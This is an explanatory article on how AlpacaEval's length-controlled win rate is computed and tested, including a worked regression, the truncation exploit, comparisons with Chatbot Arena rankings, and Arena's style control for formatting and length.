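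To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the difference in length to zero. Since tanh(0) is 0, the whole length term disappears:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{x} \text{logistic}(\text{model term} + \text{instruction term})$$

where $N$ is the number of instructions, 805 in AlpacaEval.

Researchers still use this procedure. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026) proposes a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers and includes the official length-controlled win rate in its results.

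### A worked example

Suppose that a model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's and its length weight is 0.9. Asked how tides work, it writes an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The instruction term is zero, so the sum is

$$-0.4 + 0.9 \cdot \tanh(1) = -0.4 + 0.69 = 0.29$$

and the regression predicts a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term the sum is −0.4, which gives 40%. The model looks slightly better than the baseline on this instruction, but the regression attributes the lead to length.

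Another instruction in the example asks for a birthday message. The baseline is poor at writing these, so the instruction term is 2. The model's answer is half a standard deviation longer than the baseline's.

| Instruction | Model term | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how tides work | −0.40 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 57.1% | 40.1% |
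| Write a birthday message | −0.40 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 88.2% | 83.2% |
| Average | | | | 72.7% | 61.7% |

Removing the length term lowers the model's win probability by 17 points on tides and 5 on the birthday message. The drop is smaller for the birthday message because its answers are closer in length and because the logistic curve is flatter at high probabilities, so the same change in the sum changes the probability less. Because of this curve, each sum has to be converted into a probability before averaging. Averaging the two sums first and then converting the result would give 65% instead of 62%.

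The judge's verdicts affect the length-controlled score only through the fitted weights. If the judge had given the tides answer a probability of 0.95 and the weights had stayed the same, that instruction would still contribute 40%. But over all 805 instructions, the predictions that include length average roughly the raw win rate, because a logistic regression with a constant term matches the average outcome in its data. The gap between a model's raw and length-controlled scores is therefore the regression's estimate of how much length raised or lowered the raw score.

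The score therefore describes a model's answers as a group. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of biases in reward models, considers this kind of adjustment useful for reducing the effect of wordiness on leaderboards. Choosing the best of 64 answers to a single prompt is a different problem, because a correction fitted across all prompts can remove the overall link between score and length but leave or overcorrect the link among answers to the same prompt.

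### Fitting the weights

The baseline is the same in every comparison, so its strength $\theta_b$ and its $\psi_b$ can be set to zero without changing any prediction. That leaves three parameters for each model and one for each instruction. With 128 models and 805 instructions, the regression estimates 1,189 parameters from 103,040 verdicts.

Dubois and colleagues estimate them in this order:

1. They fit one regression to the verdicts on all the models, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at 1. From this they keep only the 805 instruction difficulties.
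2. For each model separately, they estimate its strength, its length weight and its $\psi_m$ from its own 805 verdicts, using the difficulties from step 1.
3. They set the length difference to zero, predict a probability for every instruction, and average.

Step 1 must fix $\psi_m - \psi_b$ because the regression multiplies it by the difficulty $\gamma_x$. Doubling every $\gamma_x$ and halving every $\psi$ would give the same predictions, so the data can't determine both scales.

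In each fit, the software looks for the weights that minimize the cross-entropy loss, which for one verdict is

$$-\left[f \log q + (1-f)\log(1-q)\right]$$

where $f$ is the judge's probability for the evaluated model's answer and $q$ is the regression's prediction. The loss is smallest when the two are equal, and it works with fractional verdicts such as 0.55.

The researchers also use L2 regularization, which discourages extreme weights by adding a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. They combine this with five-fold cross-validation, which fits the regression on four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has served as the test. Analysts commonly use the results to choose the penalty's strength. Overfitting is a minor danger with 805 verdicts and three weights per model, but the precaution helps if someone applies the method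 to a smaller benchmark.

Adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores, because each model's weights depend only on its own verdicts and the stored difficulties. If adding a model meant refitting everything jointly, a published score could move by a few tenths of a point even though neither the model nor the judge had changed. The drawback of storing the difficulties is that they reflect the models on the leaderboard when the developers estimated them. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that re-estimating them would be more accurate, but they don't think it is worth constantly updating the leaderboard.

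### Why the result is still a win rate

The corrected score keeps the basic properties of a raw win rate. For example, the baseline scores 50% when compared with itself. The strengths cancel, the lengths are equal, and the two $\psi$ values are the same, so all three terms are zero, and logistic(0) is 50%.

Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term. This is obvious for the model and instruction terms, which are differences. It also holds for length, because tanh(−2) is the negative of tanh(2). The logistic function satisfies

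$$\text{logistic}(-s) = 1 - \text{logistic}(s)$$

so the two scores always add up to 100. In the tides example, the model scores 40.1% against the baseline at equal length, and the baseline scores 59.9% against the model. Any other covariate that is zero for identical answers and changes sign when the answers are swapped would preserve these properties too.

Simpler corrections often don't keep a model at 50% against itself or make two models' scores against each other add up to 100. For example, before the regression, members of the AlpacaEval community proposed dividing the win rate by some function of the answers' lengths. Dubois and colleagues tried several versions and found that one worked surprisingly well, but dividing by length generally has neither property.

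The regression can also predict results against a different baseline. If one model's strength is 0.3 above the baseline's and another's is 0.4 below it, their strengths differ by 0.7. Without the instruction term, the regression predicts that the stronger model would win 67% of equal-length comparisons between them. The judge has never compared these two models, so the prediction depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

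### The truncation attack

A correction for length creates a new way to cheat. Suppose a developer keeps only the answers that clearly beat the baseline's and are about as long, and cuts every other answer down to a few characters. The judge will reject the fragments, so the raw win rate will fall sharply. But the model will now lose only when its answer is much shorter than the baseline's, so a regression will attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would win nearly every comparison at equal length.

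Suppose the judge prefers the intact answers 70% of the time and the fragments 1% of the time. On the logistic scale, these rates are 0.85 and −4.60. The standardized length term is about 0 for intact answers and −1 for fragments, so the best fit is a strength of 0.85 and a very large length weight of 5.45. Setting the length term to zero then gives every instruction a 70% chance of a win, including those where the model returned a useless fragment.

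Dubois and colleagues tried the attack on GPT-4's answers. Length control without a penalty on the length weight raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a weak penalty on large values of the length weight, $\phi_{m,b}$, so that the fit attributes poor results to low strength first and to length only for what remains. This lowered the score to 12.2% and had almost no effect on the scores of ordinary models.

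The penalty removes most of the gain, but 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score. Length-normalized win rate, the best of the methods that divide by a function of length, was harder to exploit this way. Truncation raised the score by 3.6 points under that method, compared with 8.5 under the penalized regression.

Length-balanced win rate, another community proposal, did far worse: truncation raised the score by 40.8 points. It averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter answers, so the two groups count equally regardless of size. If only five answers are longer and they win 90% of the time, while the 800 shorter ones win 1%, the score is about 45%.

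Truncation is easy to spot by reading the answers, so it may not be much of a practical threat to a public leaderboard. It matters more because it shows that the regression can't separate losses caused by shortness from losses caused by something else that tends to accompany shortness.

### Where the length weight comes from

Each model's length weight is estimated from variation among its own answers, because a single average length per model wouldn't be enough. For example, a model's answers might be one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on half the instructions and one standard deviation shorter on the other half. It wins 57% of the time when its answers are longer and 25% when they are shorter, or 0.29 and −1.09 on the logistic scale. The midpoint, −0.4, is the model's strength. The gap between the two values is 1.37, and the length term changes by 1.52, from −0.76 to 0.76,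 so the length weight is 1.37 / 1.52, or about 0.9.

This calculation assumes that the longer answers won more often because they were longer. Schuler and colleagues list the conditions under which data can identify a controlled direct effect. One is that nothing unmeasured affects both the cause and the outcome, which AlpacaEval largely meets by design because every model answers the same instructions. Another condition, which is much harder to guarantee, is that nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome.

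As in Polyrating, the length weight partly reflects real quality if a model's longer answers are also its better ones, for example because it excels at coding and writes long answers to coding questions. If the model's answers are also longer than the baseline's on average, the correction lowers its score too much. In the tides example, if half of the 0.69 in the length term came from better content, the fair equal-length score would be 49%, not 40%.

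The estimated weight on length can also be too small. If a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its long answers are worse than its short ones, which hides some of the judge's preference for length. The correction then leaves a wordy model with part of its unfair advantage.

The instruction term helps only a little. It gives each instruction a single difficulty shared by all models and adjusts only how closely each model follows that pattern, so it can't represent a strength in coding that only one model has. No statistical test can rule out such hidden causes, because the data don't include them. Schuler and colleagues recommend sensitivity analyses, which calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion.

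Character count may also be an imperfect measure of what the judge responds to. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content every time, while obvious filler counted against an answer. If apparent detail sways a judge, character count is a noisy measure of it. According to Schuler and colleagues, noise in a mediator usually makes the indirect effect look too small and leaves the rest in the direct effect. In one of their examples, the indirect effect comes out about 20% too small even with a measure that statisticians would consider acceptably reliable. Padding that looks like substance could therefore still raise an AlpacaEval score that has no link with character count.

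### When a model is always longer

The calculation above also requires some of the model's answers to be longer than the baseline's and some shorter, or at least some to be close to equal in length. Schuler and colleagues call this condition positivity: every value of the mediator must be possible for every value of the cause. A model that always writes much more than the baseline violates it. None of its answers show what happens at equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate.

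In the extreme case, the data can't separate strength from length at all. If every answer is several standard deviations longer than the baseline's, tanh is close to 1 for all of them, and the length term is the same constant every time. Now compare two explanations of a 65% win rate:

| Explanation | Strength relative to baseline | Length weight | Predicted win rate | Length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
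| The model is better | 0.6 | 0.0 | 65% | 65% |
| The model is worse but longer | −0.4 | 1.0 | 65% | 40% |

Both fit the verdicts equally well, and more verdicts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. *OSCAR* (2026), which proposes a correction for several judge biases, gives the general rule that comparisons identify a bias only if their design separates its effect from the competitors' scores. AlpacaEval can often do this because it assumes that a model has the same strength across hundreds of answers of different lengths. Xu and colleagues prove that the separation is impossible when every answer has its own unknown quality and one fixed length.

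When the data can't show whether a model wins because its answers are longer or because they are better, the penalty determines the result. It keeps the length weight small, so the fit attributes the wins to quality, and a model that is always wordy tends to keep its advantage. The fit likewise attributes the losses of a model that is always brief to lower quality. The penalty that protects the benchmark against truncated answers therefore also limits the correction for a model that is consistently concise but isn't gaming the benchmark. The penalty hardly affected the ordinary models on the leaderboard, which suggests that most of them vary enough in length to avoid this problem.

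In milder cases, the shape of tanh determines the result. Suppose a model's answers are always between half and one and a half standard deviations longer than the baseline's. The fit can measure how the verdicts change within that range, and tanh then extends the curve down to a length difference of zero. If the judge gives a fixed bonus to any noticeably longer answer, the verdicts will barely change within the range, and the regression will miss most of the bonus.

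An evaluator can check for this problem by counting how many pairs of answers have similar lengths. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that adapts open models to medicine, compared each adapted model with its original version on 516 questions. For four of the models, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length, too few for a reliable comparison. A regression would still produce a length-controlled score for these models, but mostly by extrapolation.

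When enough pairs of answers have similar lengths, the win rate on those pairs provides a check that doesn't depend on the shape of a regression curve. The adapted version of EuroLLM 22B won 59.0% of all comparisons with its original but only 45.5% of those with answers of similar length. The second figure isn't necessarily right either, because the questions on which two models write equally long answers may be unusual in other ways. But a large gap between it and a regression's estimate would be a warning sign.

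Even a perfectly estimated score would depend on the choice to set the length difference to zero. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when the effect of a mediator varies with the cause, the controlled direct effect depends on the value at which the analyst holds the mediator. This applies to AlpacaEval because it gives each model its own length weight. For example, at equal length, a model with a strength of −0.4 and a length weight of 0.9 would score 40%, and one with a strength of −0.2 and a length weight of 0.2 would score 45%. If each wrote answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, they would score 57% and 49%, reversing their order. Dubois and colleagues describe the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption about what users of the benchmark want to know.

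They also ran an experiment that comes close to testing the prediction directly. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model, to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible, and compared these answers with its usual ones. If the instruction changed only the length and the correction were exact, both versions would score 50% after length control. The detailed version scored 64.3% before length control and 51.6% after it. The concise version rose from 22.9% to 41.9%, still about 8 points below 50%. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out things a reader would want.

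## Did length control bring AlpacaEval closer to human rankings?

Length control brought AlpacaEval closer to human rankings for the models available in 2024. There is little later evidence, and in the most recent comparison, from 2025, the corrected scores matched the human ranking no better than the raw ones.

### Asking for short or detailed answers

Before turning to human votes, Dubois and colleagues checked whether the correction made scores less sensitive to length. Besides GPT-4 Turbo, they asked five other models for concise and detailed answers. These are the win rates in percent, with each raw rate followed by the length-controlled (LC) one:

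| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: LC | Usual: raw | Usual: LC | Detailed: raw | Detailed: LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
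| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

The researchers measured sensitivity with a normalized standard deviation, which describes how much a model's three scores vary relative to their size. On average it fell from 25% to 10%. (A comparison table in the same paper gives 26% for the raw win rate.)

The improvement varied by model. On the logistic scale that the regression uses, length control removed almost all of the gap between Mixtral's concise and detailed scores and about four fifths of GPT-4 Turbo's. It removed only about two fifths of the gap for Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, and none of it for Alpaca 7B.

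Even after length control, asking a model for detail could improve its standing. Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 had almost the same raw win rate with their usual answers, and asking Claude for detail put it almost nine points ahead. With length control, the same request took Claude from five points behind GPT-4 to a tie.

### The rise from 0.94 to 0.98

Making a score less sensitive to length doesn't necessarily bring it closer to what people prefer, so Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's for the 38 models that appeared on both. Length control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. (*RainbowPO* (2024), which summarizes the project's code repository, gives the starting figure as 0.93.) Assuming no ties, these correlations imply that the root-mean-square difference between a model's two positions fell from about 3.8 places to 2.2.

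The researchers used a bootstrap test, which resamples the data at random many times, to see how easily chance could produce such an improvement. The p-value was 0.07, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The result is encouraging, but 38 models aren't enough to rule out luck. The developers also designed the correction with the Arena as their target, so a comparison with new models or a later ranking would be stronger evidence.

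### What a correlation between rankings leaves open

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the judge gets individual verdicts right. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 600 of 1,000 prompts. A judge that also prefers A on 600 prompts gives the same win rate, but it could agree with people on as few as 200 of the 1,000.

A benchmark can also correlate highly with human rankings and still fail to separate models of similar quality. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two further measures. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Confident agreement is the average score across model pairs, where a pair scores 1 if the benchmark and the Arena both separate the two models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either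 can't separate them.

They applied these measures to 20 leading models, using the Arena ranking of April 13, 2024:

| Benchmark | Spearman | Kendall | Separability | Confident agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.93 | 0.80 | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.92 | 0.78 | 83.2% | 82.5% |
| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.64 | 22.6% | 26.6% |

(The average for confident agreement must leave out some pairs, because Arena-Hard's figure is higher than its separability.)

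MT-Bench, an older benchmark with an LLM judge, has nearly the same Spearman correlation as AlpacaEval but can separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs. The Kendall correlation shows part of the difference. Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so AlpacaEval's 0.78 means that it reversed about 21 of them.

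Length-controlled AlpacaEval has a lower Spearman correlation in this study than the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues found, probably because the 20 models here are closer in strength than their 38. The study doesn't include AlpacaEval's raw win rate, so we can't tell from it whether length control helped. It also comes from the developers of Arena-Hard, several of whom worked on Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard's 500 prompts come from Chatbot Arena users, which gives it an advantage in matching the Arena's rankings.

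The number of instructions also limits how well a benchmark can separate models of similar quality. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) calculated how many are needed when the judge compares each model only with a baseline. An instruction helps to separate two models only if their verdicts against the baseline differ. If the better model wins on 55% of those instructions, 617 of them are needed for an 80% chance of detecting its lead. On the newer Arena-Hard v2.0, between 39% and 55% of instructions were uninformative, depending on the baseline, which raises the total number of instructions needed to between 1,012 and 1,372. AlpacaEval has 805. It may need fewer because its fractional verdicts carry more information than the wins, losses and ties used in this calculation, but a small lead on AlpacaEval can easily be noise.

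### Which models rose and fell

Length control mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The biggest losses near the top of the leaderboard went to open models that had gone through preference training, in which developers train a model toward answers that people or another model rated as better. These are examples from the leaderboard of March 19, 2024, when the baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters:

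| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | +9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | +5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
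| PairRM-Yi 34B Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Snorkel's version of Mistral scored almost six points above Claude 3 Opus before the length correction and more than ten points below it afterwards. Dubois and colleagues consider such changes consistent with the idea that open models had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

The table supports a weaker claim, that length had raised some models' scores. The three models that fell eight places all wrote longer answers than the baseline, but Qwen1.5, also an open model, rose five places. Guanaco's fall is weak evidence of exploitation, because scores at the bottom of the leaderboard were so close together that it fell 12 places by losing half a point.

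Long answers can also be a side effect of training. The three models' names include PairRM, a model that ranks candidate answers. If PairRM favored length, models trained on its choices would become wordier even if nobody was targeting AlpacaEval. *RM-Bench* (2024) offers some support for this. It tested how reliably reward models preferred a concise good answer to a wordy bad one. Chat models gained more from length control when the reward model used to train them did better on this test.

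In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most preference-training methods raised a small model's raw win rate, but many also lowered its length-controlled win rate. This is the expected result if training often rewards length, whether or not developers intend it.

### Two simpler corrections

The two community proposals are simpler to compute than the regression. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rates on answers longer and shorter than the baseline's:

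$$\text{length-balanced} = \frac{W_{\text{longer}} + W_{\text{shorter}}}{2}$$

Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 600 instructions and wins 60% of them, and writes the shorter answer on 205 and wins 30%. Its raw win rate is 52%, but its length-balanced win rate, the average of those two rates, is 45%. This method doesn't assume any particular form for the relationship between length and the verdict. However, it balances only which answer is longer, not by how much. If the longer answers are 800 characters longer and the shorter ones only 100 characters shorter, the average still favors a wordy model.

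The length-normalized win rate instead divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length, $\bar{d}$. The version that worked best has the form

$$\text{length-normalized} \propto \frac{\text{winrate}(m,b)}{\text{logistic}(\bar{d}/T)}$$

where the temperature $T$ sets how quickly the adjustment grows. Suppose we scale the result so that a model whose answers are as long as the baseline's keeps its raw score. With a raw win rate of 60%, a model whose average difference equals $T$ drops to 41%. A model that is shorter by the same amount rises to 112%, which is impossible for a win rate. The method also applies the same adjustment to every model with the same average length, even if length had little effect on the judge's verdicts for one of them. But because it doesn't estimate a separate length weight for each model, it is harder to exploit by truncation than the regression.

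| Score | Spearman correlation with the Arena | Sensitivity to prompts about length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% |

The regression ranked first on both measures. Since even the gap between 0.94 and 0.98 could be due to chance, the smaller gaps between the three corrections are weak evidence for choosing one over another. The difference in sensitivity is a better reason to prefer the regression.

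If almost all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) suggests prompting the model for shorter ones, and vice versa. That would fill the gap in the data, but the instruction could also change the quality of the answers.

### Later comparisons with the Arena

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) provides the best independent support for length control. It compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 20 models with the Arena ranking of September 15, 2024. Length control raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.81 to 0.95 and the Kendall correlation from 0.63 to 0.82. It also reduced the number of model pairs ranked in opposite order from 35 to 17 out of 190. However, this Arena ranking was itself adjusted for length and formatting, so some of the improvement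 may only show that the two length corrections agree.

Xu and colleagues also had the judge compare every pair of models instead of comparing each model with a single baseline. With length control, this reduced the number of reversed pairs only from 17 to 13, so correcting for length mattered more than adding opponents. The choice of baseline can still change the order considerably. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking.

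GPT-4 Turbo may be a poor choice of baseline for AlpacaEval. In a test with 11 models and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the ranking from each baseline with the ranking from judging every pair of models directly. Using the preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline reversed the order of 6 of the 55 pairs, while using Mixtral 8x22B reversed only one. A very strong baseline beats most models on most instructions, so the results give little information about how those models compare with each other.

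Other checks from 2024 found lower correlations between length-controlled AlpacaEval and the Arena. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.82 in a comparison of nine models, and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports 0.30 for another small set. With so few models, a few swaps in the ranking can change the correlation greatly. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 with an Arena ranking adjusted for style and based on difficult English prompts.

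The most recent comparison is less favorable to length control. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tested 23 models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against the Arena ranking of April 18, 2025:

| AlpacaEval score | Correlation with style-adjusted Arena | Correlation with unadjusted Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.761 | 0.839 |
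| Length-controlled win rate | 0.746 | 0.815 |

The differences are too small to show that length control did harm, but its advantage had disappeared. Length control moved some models closer to their Arena positions and others further away. GPT-4o rose from sixth to second among the 23 models, and the Arena ranked it third. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 11th to 13th, although the Arena ranked it fifth. After length control, it was almost six points behind Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller model that the Arena ranked 16th.

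Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to rank, since every judge-based benchmark they tested had a lower correlation with human rankings than its developers had reported. AlpacaEval's correlation fell especially far. Length control helped when the researchers averaged each model's AlpacaEval rank with its rank on IFEval, which uses simple programs to check whether a model follows explicit instructions. The averaged ranks had a correlation of 0.925 with the style-adjusted Arena when they used the length-controlled score and 0.891 when they used the raw score, but IFEval alone reached 0.919.

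### Models trained to please a judge

The decline may also have happened because developers began to optimize for the corrected score. Liu and colleagues' results can't test this, but studies of training methods show how much such optimization can raise the score. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports a length-controlled win rate of 53.0% for a tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, above the GPT-4 Turbo baseline of 50%. The standard version of that model scored 20.0% in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

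Length can't explain this result, because the tuned model's answers averaged 1,794 characters, fewer than the baseline's. On Arena-Hard, the same model won only 36.0% of its comparisons, even though that benchmark's usual baseline is an older and weaker GPT-4. Arena-Hard's prompts are more technical, which may explain part of the gap. The tuning may also have taught the model a style that scores especially well on AlpacaEval.

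Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that GPT-4o had rated, and GPT-4o was also the judge in the evaluation. The tuned model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, overtaking the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model may have improved, but it may also have learned GPT-4o's preferences. The correlations with the Arena offer little help in separating these explanations, because they come from models the public site had already ranked, not from experimental versions tuned on a judge's preferences.

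Researchers still rely on the 2024 result. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses the length-controlled win rate because it "correlates best with Chatbot Arena", citing Dubois and colleagues. Tsai and colleagues are more careful and point out that the strong correlation applies to the default judge and baseline, neither of which they used.

There is no published comparison of length-controlled AlpacaEval with a human ranking later than April 2025. The closest substitute is Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, which used Arena scores from September 2025. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the average Kendall correlation with the human ranking was 0.48, so about a quarter of the pairs of models were in the wrong order. Comparing every model with every other, instead of with a single baseline, raised the correlation only to 0.495, which suggests that most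 of the disagreement came from the judge or the prompts.

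## How do leaderboards correct for formatting and tone as well as length?

AlpacaEval's regression adjusts an LLM judge's verdicts only for length. In August 2024, the operators of Chatbot Arena introduced style control, which applies the same idea to human votes and adjusts for formatting as well as length. Later versions also adjust for tone, emoji and the time an answer takes to load.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

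LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the first version. For every battle, the software measures the length of each answer in tokens and counts its headers, bold passages and lists. The differences between the two answers enter the Bradley–Terry regression as four covariates:

$$s = \text{strength}_A - \text{strength}_B + \sum_{j=1}^{4} w_j z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the difference between the answers in feature $j$, and $w_j$ is that feature's style coefficient. As before, logistic($s$) is the probability that A wins. The operators estimate the strengths and the style coefficients together in a single fit to all the votes. If they estimated the strengths first, the strength of a model that always wrote long answers would already include the voters' preference for length, and a second regression would underestimate the effect of length.

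The differences are relative, not absolute. If $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two answers' values for a feature, the covariate is

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

where "normalize" rescales the values so that the coefficients of different features can be compared. Before this rescaling, the same gap of 20 tokens can be trivial or large:

| Longer answer | Shorter answer | Gap | Relative difference |
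|---|---|---|---|
| 520 tokens | 500 tokens | 20 | 0.02 |
| 40 tokens | 20 tokens | 20 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 500 | 0.33 |

A reader would hardly notice the length gap in the first row, but in the second row one answer is twice as long as the other. AlpacaEval's formula divides the gap by a standard deviation that is the same for all of a model's answers, so it would treat the first two rows alike.

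The relative measure suits length better than formatting. If one answer has a single bold phrase and the other has none, the formula gives 1, its maximum, and it gives the same value for thirty bold phrases against none. Twelve against ten gives only 0.09. The covariate therefore mostly reflects whether only one of the two answers uses a given kind of formatting.

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of features and got these coefficients:

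| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the features are rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one wins 56% of the time. That is an advantage of 43 Elo points, compared with 5 for the same increase in lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text.

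Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B, and its answers are always one unit longer but formatted the same way. The raw gap in strength is 0.41, or 70 points. Length accounts for 0.25 of it, which leaves 0.16, or 27 points. At equal length, A would win 54% of the time.

People cast the Arena's votes, so its style control adjusts human preferences, not an LLM judge's. The regression estimates how people would vote if all answers had the same style, which removes part of what they preferred. Researchers usually measure a judge's bias against human votes, so this adjustment changes the standard for judges without bringing any judge closer to the original one.

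### Shared coefficients or separate ones

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each model. Arena, like Polyrating, estimates one coefficient per feature and applies it to every model.

Arena uses one length coefficient for all models, so it can estimate the effect of length for a model that is always wordy from the other models' battles. AlpacaEval has to extrapolate for such a model. Sharing the coefficient also makes the truncation attack less attractive, because one model's battles are a tiny share of the votes and would hardly change it.

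The drawback of a shared length coefficient is that it assumes length helps every model equally. Voters may reject a weak model's answers whatever their length, as AlpacaEval's judge apparently did with Guanaco 7B. The coefficient would still raise such a model's score if its answers were short and lower it if they were long.

### The ranking in 2024

LMSYS introduced style control partly to investigate two puzzles: why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. These are some of the changes in August 2024, both over all prompts and over the subset that LMSYS classified as hard:

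| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Two of the small models fell furthest, and both Claude models rose. LMSYS also names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it kept its rank over all prompts and gained only one place on hard ones. The ranks include many ties, which makes small changes hard to interpret. (Arena has since given each model a unique rank and a separate range of ranks that it could plausibly hold.)

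The new ranking matched many users' impressions better, but this doesn't show that it measured substance, because LMSYS had no independent measure to compare it with, such as expert checks of the answers.

### Choosing among correlated covariates

Answers with more lists also tend to be longer. When the regression leaves out length, lists get the credit for some of its effect, and their coefficient rises from 0.031 to 0.111. In an ordinary linear regression the relationship would be exact:

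$$w_{\text{lists}}^{\text{without length}} = w_{\text{lists}} + w_{\text{length}} \cdot \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the amount by which length rises with each unit of lists, holding the other covariates fixed. Logistic regression follows this only approximately, but the published coefficients would imply a $\delta$ of about 0.32. Almost three quarters of the apparent liking for lists was therefore a liking for longer answers. The reverse effect is small: adding the formatting features lowers the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249.

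The choice of covariates also affects the ranking. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th, and controlling for both moved it to 10th. The formatting-only regression probably overcorrected for the model's plain text, because the formatting coefficients included some of the effect of length. The May version of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 10th to 8th with length control, fell to 13th with formatting control, and stayed 10th with both.

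Including both groups avoids this problem but can make the individual coefficients unreliable. If every extra list came with the same amount of extra text, coefficients of 0.25 for length and 0.03 for lists would fit the votes as well as 0.03 and 0.25. The model strengths would be the same either way, because they depend only on the combined effect. They would differ only for a model that broke the pattern, such as one that wrote long answers without lists. In practice the features aren't perfectly correlated, and Arena has many votes, so the large coefficient for length is probably real. But LMSYS published no margins of error, and the small differences between lists, headers and bold text may mean nothing.

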